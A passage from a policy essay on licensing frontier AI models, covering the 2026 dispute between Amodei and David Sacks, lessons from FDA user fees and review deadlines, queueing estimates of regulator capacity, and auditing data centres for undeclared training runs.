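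The Trump administration preferred voluntary action. In late September, six AI companies signed an accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, had told Amodei to go ahead and stop pretending to need permission.

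A company can slow down alone, but it loses ground to its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial". Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 for everyone, which suggests that a company will go much further if its competitors must do the same.

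Sacks called the November outline regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that testing and evaluators are fixed costs, which big laboratories can absorb but which do not work for the many small custom models businesses use. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million.

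But most small custom models would fall outside rules that apply only at or near the frontier. Sacks had a better case in October, when he attacked a draft bill he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system, and he warned that this would eventually sweep in start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above that line by the end of 2028, which supports him. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones anybody can download. That may be true, but extending the full rules to them would make the problem of fixed costs worse.

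The measures in Amodei's outline also affect competition in different ways. Audits and resident evaluators favour rich companies. A waiting period holds back whoever has the strongest model, and a rival with a weaker one could use the time to catch up.

Other critics object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because the big companies originated these rules and didn't need to capture them. A proposal can be sound even if its author would profit from it, but legislators should have people without a stake in the industry set the thresholds and fees. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want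 Congress to create a new expert agency, which could supply such people if it could hire them.

### What drug approval shows

The FDA had its own capacity gap in the 1980s, when companies and patients complained that new drugs waited years for a decision. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to decide on most priority drugs within six months and most others within 12, a target it later cut to ten.

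The extra staff made reviews much faster. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the number of reviewers had risen 77 percent in the first eight years. The median time to approve an ordinary new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues found in 2003 that the number of staff explained the faster reviews, whatever the source of the money, so taxes would probably have worked as well as fees.

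The deadlines had a cost. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at any other time:

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
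| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10 percent of drugs approved just before deadlines were withdrawn. Because withdrawals are rare, this estimate is uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from under 3 percent to 36 percent. FDA officials disputed the data. A larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before deadlines to more safety problems.

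Some reviewers probably settled their remaining doubts too quickly when time ran out. Difficult drugs might also take longer to review and so end up near the deadline, but that can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadline, which had taken even longer.

An AI regulator could copy the FDA's staffing but soften its deadlines. A reviewer who finds a specific, unexplained result should be able to extend a review by a fixed period without a political fight, and the regulator should publish how many approvals it grants in the last days before a deadline. Congress has to renew the FDA's fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry beforehand. An AI regulator with only five large fee payers would be more exposed to pressure from them, so legislators should set the fees themselves and make them payable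 whether or not a licence is granted.

### Backlogs and routine approvals

Adding capacity fixes backlogs more reliably than it fixes other failures. In a simple queueing model, applications arrive at random and one team reviews them in turn. If the team can finish μ reviews a year and receives λ applications, the average wait from application to decision is 1/(μ − λ) years. For a team that can finish ten reviews a year, the average wait is about ten weeks with five applications a year, six months with eight, and a year with nine. Doubling the team's capacity to 20 cuts the wait with nine applications to 33 days.

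The regulator therefore needs spare capacity, which looks wasteful in quiet months. Belfield assumed in 2024 that only a few companies could attempt frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But eight models each set a new record on Epoch AI's index in the year to August 2026, and a release licence would also have to cover strong models that set no record.

Adding capacity would only partly keep approvals from becoming routine. If 99 of every 100 applications are safe, an official who approves everything is right 99 percent of the time and draws no complaints until an unsafe system causes a disaster. More specialists would help, because they could repeat the developer's tests instead of reading its account of them. The FAA had to certify the Boeing 737 MAX before it could carry passengers, and this check failed partly because the agency did not understand the software it was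 approving. But specialists also get used to approving things. A regulator could measure this by having a separate team write deliberately flawed safety cases, mixing them with the real ones, and counting how many its reviewers approve.

### What more staff cannot fix

Faster reviews help small companies, which can't afford to pay their engineers to wait for a year, but they don't remove the cost of preparing an application. Legislators can do more about that cost by scaling fees to revenue, as Illinois already can, and by exempting models that pose little danger from the strict duties.

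Hiring reviewers does not affect developers in other countries. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if each day of waiting were a day lost. The real loss would be smaller because the company could carry on with its older models. But a country could not slow down for many generations of models without an agreement or some way of slowing its rivals. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports for this reason. A release licence can still bind foreign companies that want to sell in a large market like the EU.

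Open-weight models are harder to control. A regulator can refuse to let a domestic developer publish its weights, but it can't prevent publication abroad. It should be strictest about approving publication because publication can't be reversed. Open models soon catch up with closed ones, so withholding a closed model may allow only about half a year for repairs and other defences.

A release licence doesn't cover internal use, which is why Amodei's outline starts with training and internal use. Controlling unlicensed internal use depends partly on regulators' capacity, because officials have to detect training runs that nobody declared. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a secret training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the company's work. If a hidden run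 occupied a tenth of the chips, 30 random challenges would have about a 96 percent chance of reaching at least one of them, but the chance would fall to about 26 percent if the run occupied a hundredth.

The auditors would need staff for this, a law that let them into the data centre, and knowledge that the data centre existed. Even then, they could not tell from a chip's activity whether the company was designing its next model with help from one it had already trained with permission.
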